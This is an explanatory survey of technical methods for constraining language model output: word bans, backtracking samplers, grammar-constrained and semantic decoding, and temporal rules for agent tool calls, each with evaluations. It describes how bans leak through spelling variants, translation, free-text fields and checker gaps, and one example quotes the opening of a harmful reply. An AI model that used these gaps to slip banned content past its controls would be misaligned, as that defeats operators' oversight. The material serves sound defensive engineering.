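Software that enforces a ban has to track characters, because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) defined each ban as one particular sequence of tokens. In one of their examples, a banned Czech word still appeared in the output because a quotation mark in front of it changed how the system split the word.

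The company also has to decide whether the name counts when it is part of a longer word. Paech and colleagues count a match only if no letter touches the banned string on either side, so a ban on "cat" still allows "cation". This works for ordinary words but makes a mask more awkward. Under this rule, "Bluefin" isn't a violation until the next character is written, so a mask that allows the seventh letter must then force the model to add an eighth. If the length limit cuts the answer off after the seventh, the name stays in the answer. Banning the letters wherever they occur avoids this problem, and for a code name, losing the longer words that contain it hardly matters.

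The automaton acts late. By the time it blocks anything, the model may have written "The project's name is Blue", and it then has to continue from there. The result may be a false statement or a variant of the banned phrase, such as "Blue fin".

### Going back after a match

Paech and colleagues get round this problem by letting the model finish a banned phrase and then removing it. They designed their system, the Antislop Sampler, to rid models of the words and phrases they overuse. One version of Google's Gemma model, for instance, used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The sampler works as follows:

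1. It keeps a record of the tokens so far and of the probabilities at each step.
2. After each new token, it searches the text for banned patterns.
3. If it finds one, it returns to the token where the pattern began and discards everything from there on.
4. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a "ban strength" between 0 and 1, and draws again. The draw considers only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.
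5. If the draw picks the same token again, the sampler lets the pattern through at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

A ban of strength s is equivalent to a logit bias of about −23s. Unlike an ordinary logit bias, the penalty applies at only one position, and only after the whole banned pattern has appeared. For example, "cat" alone can't trigger a ban on "catatonic".

To compare backtracking with token bans, Paech and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write 1,000 pieces of fiction under each condition, with ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100 and gave the unrestricted model 67.8. With token bans at a bias of −100, quality had already fallen sharply at 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 the score was 28. The texts were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Backtracking removed every banned pattern at all three sizes, and its writing scored slightly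 higher than the unrestricted model's. The test covered only fiction and GPT-5's scores may be unreliable, but a gap of about 40 points is hard to explain by scoring errors.

Backtracking slows generation. Throughput fell by 69 percent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Few applications need thousands of bans, and part of the slowdown came from software that generated text in chunks and checked it only after each chunk. Paech and colleagues also tried training the bans into the model, which avoids the slowdown. The trained models dropped 83 to 92 percent of the banned patterns with little or no loss of quality, which is enough for improving style but not for protecting a secret.

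Backtracking also makes it practical to ban patterns that span a sentence, such as "It's not X, it's Y", because the model can start the sentence again. The sampler removed this construction completely from the output of a small Qwen model. An automaton could detect the pattern too, but it could only block it near the end, after the first half of the sentence has already set up the second.

Steps 4 and 5 make the ban "soft", meaning that a banned pattern can get through when the model has no good alternative. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the ban list at strength 0.2. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, with "Mural" next at 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" now has about 5 percent of that probability, but the sampler is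 set to require 10 percent, so "Tapestry" is still the only candidate and the model can write it. In their tests, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90 percent of banned patterns from ordinary writing and still allowed phrases that the prompt explicitly asked for.

For rule 1 this behaviour is exactly wrong, since a customer who asked for the code name might get it. Even full strength only multiplies the probability by 10⁻¹⁰, and the sampler can still accept the pattern if nothing else qualifies. The company would need a strict version that sets the probability to zero and never lets a match through. Each return would then block one more token at that position, and stopping would always be allowed, so with a length limit the process has to end. The company would also have to hold back the last few letters of an answer that appears on screen as the model writes it, because the sampler can't retract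 what the customer has already read. (Other systems go back when a learned score, rather than a string search, signals a problem.)

For a single name, the automaton is probably the better choice, because it is exact and fast, and it never has to retract tokens. Backtracking is more useful for long lists and for phrases that begin with harmless words.

### What a word ban leaves untouched

Both exact designs remove the string, but the model can still express the same idea. OpenAI's instructions for logit bias give the example of a sentence about making soup, where banning "pot" may lead the model to write "saucepan" instead. A developer in the forum thread *gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning* banned " sorry" to prevent apologetic refusals, but the model still refused, in a sentence that began "I'm afraid I cannot".

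A banned word can also come back in a different form. In 2023, Jon and colleagues studied bans in translation from English into Czech, a language in which most words change their endings with their role in the sentence. They translated a set of news texts, banned the words that didn't appear in a human reference translation, and translated the texts again with a model trained to follow such bans. Only 9 percent of the banned words appeared in the new translations in their exact form, but when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form, they found 34 percent. A quarter of the banned words had come back with a different ending or spelling.

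Jon and colleagues then trained a model on word stems instead of exact forms. This narrowed the gap between the two measures from 25 points to 17, but the translations were worse and 39 percent of the banned words now appeared in some form. Training had taught these models to avoid banned words but did not block them. An exact mask would have blocked the 9 percent that were exact matches, but not the other forms, because a word with a different ending is a different string.

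The Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues tests the distinction between words and ideas more directly. In Taboo, one player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using the forbidden words on the card, which are usually the most obvious clues. A good player keeps to the ban and still gets the idea across. The researchers used 194 Italian cards and two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They counted a description as compliant if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same stem, and not the target word itself. The table gives the percentage of compliant descriptions:

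| Model | No mention of the ban | Ban stated in the prompt | Fixed token mask | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

Under the fixed mask, neither model ever produced a forbidden word or a related form. The remaining failures broke the rules of the game by including the target word, which wasn't on the list and which the prompt hadn't told the models to avoid. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b did better when the prompt stated the ban than under the mask, because it named the target in 2.1 percent of descriptions rather than 7.7 percent. With backtracking, gpt-oss-20b still produced forbidden words in about 1 percent of descriptions, so that implementation must have had a gap.

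Candussio and colleagues then tested automatically whether the descriptions still conveyed the target. They gave each description to a model and checked whether the target's first token was among the model's ten most likely guesses. With Gemma as both writer and judge, 24.7 percent of the unrestricted descriptions passed, compared with 17.5 percent under the mask, 17.0 percent with backtracking and 11.3 percent when the prompt stated the ban. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the pass rates were lower, from 9.3 percent without a ban to 3.6 percent with prompting.

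Eight volunteers did better, guessing the target from 38.1 percent of the descriptions written under masks or backtracking and from 23.4 percent of those written under a prompted ban. These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that blocking the words hides the idea better than asking the model to avoid them.

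All these guess rates are low, and the models' weakness seems to explain much more of this than the ban does, though the fall from 24.7 to about 17 percent in Gemma's own judgments suggests that a ban does suppress ideas to some extent. Some descriptions had nothing to do with the target. Under a generation-time ban, Gemma described "semolina" as a small, salty drop of liquid, such as a tear. When the volunteers wrote descriptions for each other, they guessed 85 percent of the targets from carefully written descriptions and 95 percent from spontaneous ones, and most of these descriptions also kept to the ban. A capable speaker can therefore convey nearly any target without the forbidden words, and larger models are likely to come closer to that than the two in this study.

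The generation-time bans also sometimes made the model switch out of Italian, a side effect that matters for any ban list in a single language. The model switched in about 6 percent of the descriptions that the volunteers saw from this condition, most often to English, French or Spanish. With the prompted ban, the descriptions stayed in Italian.

For rule 1, an exact ban guarantees that no answer contains the letters of "bluefin" in a row, in any mix of capitals. The assistant could still give the name away by writing "Blue fin", mentioning a project named after a large tuna, or replying in French, where the fish is "thon rouge". The company can add such strings to the list as it thinks of them, and the guarantee will then cover them too.

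## Forcing the output to follow a grammar

A word ban lists what may not appear and permits everything else. This works for a code name, but for rule 2 the company would have to list every query that changes data, which it can't do. It is easier to describe the queries the assistant may write and block the rest, as grammar-constrained decoding does. The developer supplies a formal grammar, and at every step a checker masks the tokens that can't lead to a text the grammar permits. Most developers use the method to get output that other software can read, such as JSON or program code, but it can also enforce a policy.

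### Regular and context-free grammars

A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that defines a set of strings, usually an infinite one. Regular grammars define the sets that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads one character at a time and stores only its current state. The seven-state automaton for "Bluefin" is an example, and regular grammars can describe dates or phone numbers just as easily.

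Nested structures are harder. To check that "((1+2)+3)" closes all its brackets, a program has to keep track of how many are open, and there is no upper limit to that number. A context-free grammar can describe nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. Bhat and colleagues use one with two rules for sums in brackets:

- A sum is a value, or a value followed by "+" and another sum.
- A value is a number, or a sum inside brackets.

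A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, recognises such a set. It puts an entry on the stack at each opening bracket and removes it at the matching closing bracket.

A developer could limit the depth of nesting and stay with a finite automaton, but the automaton grows quickly. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula for the number of states it needs. Matching two types of bracket to a depth of ten levels takes 2,048 states, and each further level doubles the number. A stack avoids this growth, so engines for JSON, SQL and programming languages mostly use context-free grammars.

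### Lexer, parser and mask

Programs that read structured text usually work in two stages. A lexer groups the characters into terminals, the symbols the grammar is written in, such as a number, a keyword or a bracket. It always takes the longest match, so "12" is one number, not two. The parser, a pushdown automaton, then checks whether the terminals are in an order the grammar allows.

A model's tokens don't line up with these terminals. One token may hold part of a terminal, a whole terminal or several. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this misalignment the main source of complexity in such systems.

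The grammar of sums shows how a checker deals with it. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "1", "2", "12", "+", "(", ")", "1+", ")+", a space and the end-of-sequence token, and the model writes "(12)+1". The checker allows the space at every step, so the table leaves it out:

| Text so far | Allowed | Masked | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | "1", "2", "12", "1+", "(" | "+", ")", ")+", end | "(" |
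| "(" | "1", "2", "12", "1+", "(" | "+", ")", ")+", end | "12" |
| "(12" | "1", "2", "12", "1+", "+", ")", ")+" | "(", end | ")+" |
| "(12)+" | "1", "2", "12", "1+", "(" | "+", ")", ")+", end | "1" |
| "(12)+1" | "1", "2", "12", "1+", "+", end | "(", ")", ")+" | end |

At the third step, the lexer is in the middle of a number, since more digits could follow. The checker examines the token ")+" as follows:

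1. The character ")" can't continue a number, so the lexer passes the finished number to the parser and starts a new terminal.
2. The character "+" can't continue a bracket, so the lexer passes on ")" and starts another terminal.
3. The parser therefore has to accept a number, then ")", then "+". It can, because the stack holds an open bracket.

At the last step the lexer is again in the middle of a number, but the stack is empty, so the checker masks the same token. A lookup table that records only the lexer's state would get one of these two cases wrong. Cao and colleagues give a similar example from JSON, where the token "}}" closes two nested objects at once. The second brace is legal only if the outer object already has all its required fields.

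Running the lexer and parser on every token at every step would be far too slow for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. Park and colleagues' algorithm, GreatGramma, does most of the computation before generation starts. For each lexer state and each token, it records which terminals the token would complete and which terminal could come next. It then sorts these short sequences of terminals by whether the parser would accept them always, never, or only with some stacks. During generation, it tests only the last group. In tests with simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, the preparation took between 25 seconds and about four minutes, and computing each mask took 5 to 32 milliseconds.

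Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, also analyse the possible stacks in advance, and their method takes only about 2.5 microseconds per mask. The preparation is heavier, taking up to 80 minutes and about 250 gigabytes of memory for SQL, but a provider has to do it only once for each grammar and vocabulary.

### A machine-checked proof

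A checker's soundness and completeness concern single steps. A sound checker allows only tokens that keep a viable prefix viable, and a complete checker allows all such tokens.

Alpay and Senturk prove that an exact mask depends only on the set of permitted strings. Two grammars that define the same set therefore produce the same mask at every step, though one may need much more computation than the other. If two engines produce different masks for the same set of strings, at least one has a bug.

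Bhat and colleagues used Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, to prove that GreatGramma is sound and complete. They proved that, after any viable prefix, the checker allows any given token exactly when some further sequence of tokens would complete a grammatical text, and allows the end-of-sequence token exactly when the text is already grammatical. The proof is about 9,400 lines long, including an example for a simple form of JSON. They believe it is the first such proof for a complete algorithm of this kind.

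While writing it, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published algorithm. To let a model stop before writing anything, the original lexer accepted the end-of-sequence token in its starting state, but some lexers return to that state partway through a terminal. Suppose a terminal must be "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. After "ab", the lexer is back in its starting state, so it would let the model stop with the terminal unfinished. They fixed this by adding a separate starting state that the lexer never re-enters.

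The theorem assumes that no terminal is empty, that neither the lexer nor the parser has states from which it can't finish, and that every character is a token by itself. Some real vocabularies break the last assumption because they build rarer characters from several tokens, and Li and colleagues found that GreatGramma's lexer rejected some valid text for this reason.

The assumption about whitespace is the most restrictive. GreatGramma looks only one terminal beyond those that a token completes, and relies on the lexer being able to produce any sequence of terminals after that. This is true if the model can always put a separator between two terminals. In a grammar that requires two numbers in a row but permits no space, however, any digit after "1" would join the first number. The checker would still treat a second number as possible, and so would allow a prefix that nothing could complete.

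The proof therefore requires a whitespace character that ends any terminal before it and that the parser ignores. In the JSON example this is the line break, since a space can occur inside a quoted string. Python and YAML (a format for configuration files) use line breaks and indentation to express structure, so a parser can't ignore them. Bhat and colleagues warn that such languages may not meet the condition. Quoted strings in SQL can contain line breaks, so a GreatGramma checker for SQL would need a grammar that keeps at least one whitespace character, such as the tab, out of strings.

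The theorem also takes a finished lexer and parser as given, so it doesn't show that they match the written grammar or the rule its writer intended. The verified program includes a slow search, which Bhat and colleagues chose because it made the proof clearer. A fast engine therefore needs a separate argument that it computes the same masks.

### Errors in working engines

The bug in GreatGramma's lexer was small compared with the problems Park and colleagues found in other engines. They wrote five programs for each of their three grammars and fed them to each engine token by token. SynCode masked valid tokens in the Go programs. XGrammar couldn't compile the Java grammar, and on the other two it crashed or went into an endless loop. According to Bhat and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Park's earlier paper, some engines also produced text outside the grammar. Li and colleagues explain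 that SynCode can do this because it saves time by considering only the first two terminals in each token, which lets some invalid tokens through.

Engines have improved since then. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested five, including their own, on Java, Go, SQL and JSON, and most handled more than 99 percent of the samples correctly. XGrammar now handled at least 99.7 percent correctly in every language. But an engine called Formatron accepted only about 67 percent of the SQL queries because it didn't allow queries to rename a column, and LLGuidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex. The SQL, Java and Go samples were all valid, so those tests could only show whether an engine blocked valid code, and an engine that allowed every token would have scored 100 percent on them.

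Arjmandi reports a test that looks for errors in both directions. It uses JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying which fields a JSON object must have and what each may contain. An engine has to translate each schema into a grammar, and may refuse if it doesn't support some feature. The test covered 315 schemas:

| Engine | Refused the schema | Blocked valid JSON | Accepted invalid JSON |
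|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 79 | 0 | 68 |
| LLGuidance | 62 | 3 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 0 | 27 | 37 |

A refusal is the least harmful failure because the developer finds out at once, while the other errors are silent. Arjmandi says that all 68 wrong acceptances by GRID, his own system, come from limits on values that it was designed to ignore. Its masks may follow its grammar exactly, but the grammar is looser than the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) therefore distinguishes between schemas that an engine accepts, schemas for which the outputs are valid in tests, and schemas that the engine translates exactly. Only exact translation gives a guarantee, and testing can't establish that a translation is exact because a schema usually permits infinitely many objects.

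A grammar can also be stricter than the rule it is meant to enforce. JSON objects mean the same whatever order their fields come in, but Cao and colleagues prove that a context-free grammar allowing k required fields in any order can need to grow exponentially with k. Some engines avoid this by fixing the order, which blocks valid outputs. Cao and colleagues measured the effect on a diffusion language model, a type that fills in several tokens at once, in a test of calling software functions. The model scored 37 percent with a fixed order and 82 percent when the fields could come in any order. Their engine tracks which fields the model has already written, so the grammar doesn't have to list every combination.

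A company that uses a hosted model depends on the provider's engine. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that enforces a JSON schema by masking, but each supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). With a 369-field schema for company financial filings, no output was valid, even in this mode.

### Read-only queries

GRID is designed for rules like the company's second one. It builds the permitted language in three layers. The first is a grammar of the database's SQL dialect. The second removes the grammar rules that a given role may not use, such as those for "delete" and "update". The third limits table and column names to a list taken from the database.

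In Arjmandi's example, an analyst may read the tables "employees", "employees_public" and "orders", but not "salaries". The model has written "select * from emplo". The mask allows the token "yees" because it completes "employees", and "y" because "employ" can still become "employees". It blocks "yer" because no permitted name begins with "employer". Before the model started the table name, the mask also blocked "sal". A mask that checked only whether "sal" could begin some name would have allowed it, and the parser would have accepted "salaries" because it is a grammatical name.

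For rule 2, the company would keep only the statements that read data. It has to remove the others wherever they can occur, not just at the start of a query. In PostgreSQL, for instance, a "with" clause before a "select" can contain a "delete". The list of names should also cover functions, so that the assistant can call only those that someone has checked for side effects.

Arjmandi states four guarantees, each with preconditions. One is about speed: the cost of checking each token stays nearly constant as the output grows. The other three are about the queries themselves:

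- Soundness: every token keeps the query viable. This requires exact masks, the restricted name lists and a hard mask of minus infinity.
- Completeness: no token that could lead to a permitted query is blocked. The vocabulary must be able to spell every byte, the grammar must have no rules that lead nowhere, and the lexer must be able to read every name on the list.
- Termination: every output that ends without an error is a complete query. This requires control over the whole generation loop and a limit long enough to finish in.

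The mask must be hard because each step depends on the previous one leaving a viable prefix, and the mask allows only tokens that keep it viable. With a soft penalty, a forbidden token keeps some probability, and once the model picks it, no later mask can repair the query. With the penalty from the toy example in the first section, roughly one query in 500 would begin with "delete". An approximate mask causes the same problem, so GRID makes the request wait if an exact mask isn't ready in time.

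The condition on names came up when Arjmandi tested GRID on Spider, a collection of English questions with matching SQL queries. One database had a column called "Official_ratings_(millions)", but GRID's rule for column names didn't allow brackets. The model could begin the name but not finish it, and the mask eventually blocked every token. GRID now checks every name before generation starts.

Whether GRID can finish a query before the length limit depends on how it is installed. If it runs the generation loop itself, it tracks how many tokens the shortest legal ending needs and writes that ending when the limit approaches. In a test with a small model, all 1,000 queries were grammatical, but GRID had to write the ending for 706 of them. If GRID can only adjust logits inside someone else's software, it can't add tokens, and the length limit may cut a query off. This problem is common. *Stay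 Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) lists Outlines, SynCode, XGrammar and GreatGramma among the engines that ignore how many tokens remain. Its decoder computes an upper bound on the tokens needed to finish and drops any choice that would exceed the limit. The paper proves that this decoder returns a grammatical output whenever the ending it computes at the start fits within the limit.

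A shortened query may still run. If the limit cuts "where id = 123" after "12", the database returns another customer's record. The query is still read-only, so rule 2 holds, but the answer is wrong. The company can prevent this by running only queries that ended with the end-of-sequence token.

Arjmandi supports these guarantees with tests and with proofs that have not been machine-checked. Tests on random inputs revealed that an earlier version reused stored masks across databases, so the names in one database affected what the model could write for another. In the current version, an exhaustive search found no way to spell a forbidden name in any of 58 combinations of role, position and target.

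### Rules about columns

Rules about verbs and tables fit a grammar well because the forbidden word alone shows the violation, but rules about columns are harder. Suppose the assistant may read card numbers in the table "gift_cards" but not in "customers", and it begins a query with "select c.card_number from". Here "c" is a temporary name that the query defines only afterwards. The query breaks the rule if "customers c" comes next, but not if "gift_cards c" does. When the model writes the column name, there isn't yet enough information to decide whether to mask it. The grammar could forbid the column name everywhere, but that would also block the harmless query.

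Arjmandi concludes that no context-free mask can enforce such rules, but his argument doesn't rule out all next-token controls. The violation is detectable as soon as the model names the table, so a checker that remembered the columns and temporary names could block "customers". A context-free grammar can't do this because the model may invent any temporary name, and the grammar would have to ensure that the same name appears in two places.

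GRID therefore checks columns after the model has finished the query. Waiting is safe because the query has no effect until the software sends it to the database. The check can look up every temporary name and work out which columns "select *" would return, since that query reads the card numbers without naming them. The company could instead give the assistant a database view that omits the forbidden columns.

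When the check finds an error, GRID can send the model a description of it and have the model try again. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of Spider queries that ran successfully from 91.3 to 94.5 percent. The share with correct results rose from 53.7 to 55.2 percent, compared with 52.9 percent for the unrestricted model. Even a query that satisfies the grammar and the column check often returns the wrong results.

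### What a schema leaves open

A grammar controls a text only as far as its rules describe it. Most schemas for an assistant include at least one field for free text, and there the rules say little more than "any string". Suppose the company requires every answer to be a JSON object with a topic from a fixed list, a reply of at most 500 characters, and a true-or-false field for passing the customer to a human. The following object is valid (the dots stand for the actual instructions):

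`{"topic": "products", "reply": "Here is how to make the poison. First, ...", "escalate": false}`

It also breaks rule 4. A checker that is sound, complete and machine-checked will still allow this object, because the object fits the schema. Inside the reply's quotation marks, the lexer accepts almost any character, so the mask removes hardly any tokens. Read-only SQL has the same gap, since a query can contain any text in a quoted string.

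The company can further restrict the field, since grammars can limit a string's characters, length, or allowed values, as *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes. The automaton for "Bluefin" can also run inside the field, but it has to read the decoded text because JSON can represent a letter by a numeric code. The checker has to test whether the text so far can still be completed under both rules together. If the schema allowed only "Bluefin" as the project name, separate masks would let the model write "Blue" and then leave it unable to finish.

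None of this limits what an ordinary sentence means. Renaming the field "safe_reply" might make a dangerous answer less likely, because the model writes the field's name before its value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) studies this effect and notes that valid syntax doesn't make a schema neutral in meaning. But the name works like an instruction in a prompt, which the model may not follow.

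The grammar can control meaning if it permits few enough replies for people to read them all. With 50 approved replies, the company could check each one and restrict the model to choosing among them. It would still have to consider which questions each reply might answer, since "yes" can confirm something dangerous. The list would also need to include a refusal, because otherwise the mask can leave the model with no way to decline. Such an assistant could handle routine requests, but it could give only explanations that someone had written in advance.

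## Enforcing rules about program behaviour and the order of actions

A grammar describes only the form of a program, so it can accept one that uses an undeclared variable, divides by zero or sends a refund before anyone has approved it. Semantic constrained decoding also masks tokens, but it applies a stronger test. Before the decoder accepts a token, a type checker or logical solver determines whether the text so far can still be completed in a way that obeys a rule about what the program means or does. Many such rules, including type safety, have no exact test, so practical systems use approximate ones.

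### Checking the programs that a prefix can become

Nagy and colleagues designed ChopChop so that developers can plug in their own rules. The developer supplies a grammar and one or more "pruners". A pruner is a function that takes a set of programs and removes those that break a rule. For each token the model proposes, the system goes through four steps:

1. It adds the token to the text and lists the ways the last word could end. After "count", for example, the name may be complete, or it may continue as "counter".
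2. It builds a description of every program that could start this way. There are usually infinitely many, but the description stays finite because, like a grammar, it can refer back to itself.
3. It applies the pruners to this set.
4. It accepts the token if any program is left.

Such a checker has to accept some unfinished code that an ordinary type checker would reject. Suppose a function must return a number and the model has written "return name", where "name" holds text. This would be an error if the line ended there, but the model can still extend it to "return name.length", which is a number.

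Nagy and colleagues tested a type pruner on 72 tasks in the programming language TypeScript, using three small models from 2023 at five levels of sampling randomness, for a total of 1,080 runs. The code compiled in 72 percent of runs without any control and in 86 percent with the type pruner. With the grammar alone, it compiled in only 60 percent, because the grammar covered just a fragment of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. The type check added between 64 and 204 milliseconds per token, while the largest of the three models needs about 81 milliseconds to produce a token without it. The model's first choice passed the check for about 96 percent of tokens.

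The same scheme can enforce quite different rules. In a second test, the models had to rewrite ten short programs without changing what they compute, and a pruner kept only programs that were provably equivalent to the original under a list of algebraic rules. When the prompt told the models how to mark off their code, they succeeded in 26 of 150 runs without control and in 124 with the pruner. With only the grammar as a control, one model introduced its answer with an English sentence, which the parser accepted as a series of function calls. The pruner would have blocked it, because a program full of undefined names can't be equivalent to the original.

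A model can get stuck even when a pruner keeps the prefix viable. In one example, a model declared a variable as a constant and later tried to reduce it inside a loop. The type pruner blocks the reduction but not the declaration, which is valid on its own and may be many lines back. Valid completions still exist, but they differ from the program the model was writing. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from this conflict. At best they fill the rest of the program with blank space or comments, and at worst they write deeply nested arithmetic that slows the checker until time runs out.

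### From required keywords to null checks

Early attempts to put security rules into decoding were much simpler. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) collected 91 programming prompts that tend to produce security flaws and wrote constraints specifying what secure code for them should contain. Each constraint was either a keyword, such as the name of a safe function, or a template, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. A program succeeded only if it was secure and passed its tests. CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, succeeded 51 percent of the time with the constraints, compared with 36 percent for a version that other researchers had trained to write secure code.

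With one common sampling method, the trained version scored 72 percent under an older measure that ignored whether the code worked. Under the stricter measure, only 29 percent of the programs it produced with the same method were both secure and correct.

A required keyword shows only that a check appears somewhere in the code. The program can still test an index after using it, or test the wrong variable. To rule out such mistakes, a checker has to follow what the program does along each path, as in *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026). It targets three errors in C programs: dividing by zero, using a variable before it has a value, and reading or writing through a null pointer. A pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds no valid one, so a program that reads through it usually crashes.

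Suppose the model is writing a function that returns element i of an array:

`long get(long *arr, int i) {`

A caller might pass a null pointer as `arr`. Whether the model may write an opening square bracket after `arr`, and so read from the array, depends on what comes before:

| Body of the function so far | May the bracket come next? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `return arr` | No | `arr` may be null, and a check written later would come too late |
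| `return arr == NULL ? 0 : arr` | Yes | The part after the colon runs only if `arr` isn't null |
| `if (arr == NULL) return 0; return arr` | Yes | The function has already returned if `arr` is null |

In the first row, the model can still recover from the block, because `return arr` also begins the second row. Recovery is harder if the model starts with `return *`, since the star means "read what this pointer points to". Blocking `arr` then leaves a star that must be followed by another pointer known to be safe. If there is none, the model can no longer insert a check. Maghera and colleagues found that almost all cases of `*arr` led to such "doomed" generations, while array accesses with brackets could often turn into a check. An exact checker would also block the star when no safe pointer is available, but a checker that accepts uncertain tokens can let it through.

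To decide on a token, AGDecode represents the unfinished program as a tree with holes where code is still missing. Each grammar rule carries logical conditions. For instance, the rule for division requires a nonzero divisor. The system translates the tree and its holes into formulas for Z3, a widely used solver, which checks whether the holes can be filled so that no input causes any of the three errors. Z3 may find that they can, find that they can't, or run out of time.

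Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver always gives the right answer. A real solver can time out, and the developer has to choose what happens then. Rejecting the token keeps the control sound but may block good code. Accepting it lets generation continue, and since each query covers the whole program so far, a later success also verifies the tokens accepted after a timeout. But if a later query fails, any of those tokens may be the cause, and AGDecode can't yet go back to replace them.

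The experiments used the second option with a limit of five seconds per query. CodeLlama-13B, one of the models in the ChopChop tests, wrote C code for 77 tasks at three levels of randomness. Of about 11,800 queries, 22 to 25 percent timed out, depending on the level of randomness. The solver typically took one or two milliseconds to find that no safe completion existed, but one to two seconds to confirm that one did, which is very slow for a single token.

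The delay depended more on how many ways the code could continue than on the length of the program. When the model has written only the "i" of an array index, the expression could become "i + 1" or any name that starts with "i", and the solver has to consider every possibility. Once the statement is complete, the query is usually simple. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement, which would require the ability to backtrack.

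The paper gives timings and examples in its evaluation but doesn't count how many finished programs were safe or passed tests. It also leaves out a full model of memory, so its guarantee doesn't cover array bounds. In the main example, the model writes `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if `arr` is null, and the checker then allows an array access inside a loop. The loop runs up to the array's size minus one, and the size is an unsigned number, which can't be negative. If the array is empty, the subtraction wraps round to a huge number, and the program reads memory outside the array. If a developer switches off assertions for the released version, the C compiler also drops the `assert` line, which removes the null check.

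### When the checker covers only part of the language

The ChopChop tests counted programs that compile, but a program can compile and still not work. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) counted programs that pass their tests. They used a TypeScript type checker that Mündler and colleagues published in 2025. It supports more of the language than ChopChop's pruner, and in Nagy and colleagues' tests it had raised the share of programs that compile to 96 percent.

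On a standard set of 159 tasks, at the lowest randomness, the same checker reduced the share of programs that passed their tests by 3 to 10 percentage points across six models. For the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the share fell from 82.3 to 72.3 percent. The unrestricted models did significantly better in all but two combinations of model, task set and randomness.

One of the failed tasks shows how the checker caused errors by blocking valid code. The model was writing a function to count palindromes and began to call a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that it had not yet defined. TypeScript allows the definition to come later, but the checker didn't support this and blocked the name after "is". The model then completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, so the program compiled but counted the wrong thing. In other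 runs, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or five minutes. The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model had written without control.

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the programs the model is likely to write, those the language permits and those the checker permits. If the checker blocks valid programs that the model tends to write, it pushes the model towards valid but unlikely programs, which are more often wrong. Training the model to write code that the checker accepts helped. Qwen 2.5's score with the checker rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, which was still below the 82.0 percent it scored without the checker.

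To separate the effect of missing features from everything else, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They then removed single features from it. One variant forbade only the optional space before an equals sign, which changes nothing about what a file can express. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference file:

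| Model | No control | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar greatly helped the weakest model but didn't help the strongest, which already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding one space ruined the strongest model's results. About 97 percent of its outputs under this rule reached the token or time limit, so it mostly failed to finish rather than writing wrong files. Forbidding comments made no difference to any of the models. A developer therefore can't use the size of a gap in the grammar to predict how much damage it will do, and has to test it with the model in question.

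These results are compatible with the gains that Nagy and colleagues found. They used weaker models, which made more type errors, and selected the 72 of 809 tasks that a programmer can solve within the part of TypeScript their system supports. The results also fit Fu and colleagues' gains in correct and secure code, because the constraints in that study required common practices that the models had probably seen many times.

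### Approvals before refunds

The hypothetical company's rule 3, that no refund goes out before someone has recorded an approval, concerns a sequence of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system for such rules, Agent-C. Developers write the rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after", and the system translates them into logic. Rule 3 would become:

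Every refund call comes after a successful approval call for the same order.

With a model whose sampling code the developer controls, Agent-C enforces the rules as follows:

1. It keeps a record of all tool calls so far, with their inputs, their outputs and any relevant data from the tools, such as who owns an order.
2. The model writes the next call under a grammar that ensures the right form.
3. When the call is complete, the system adds it to the record, and Z3 works out whether the record can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
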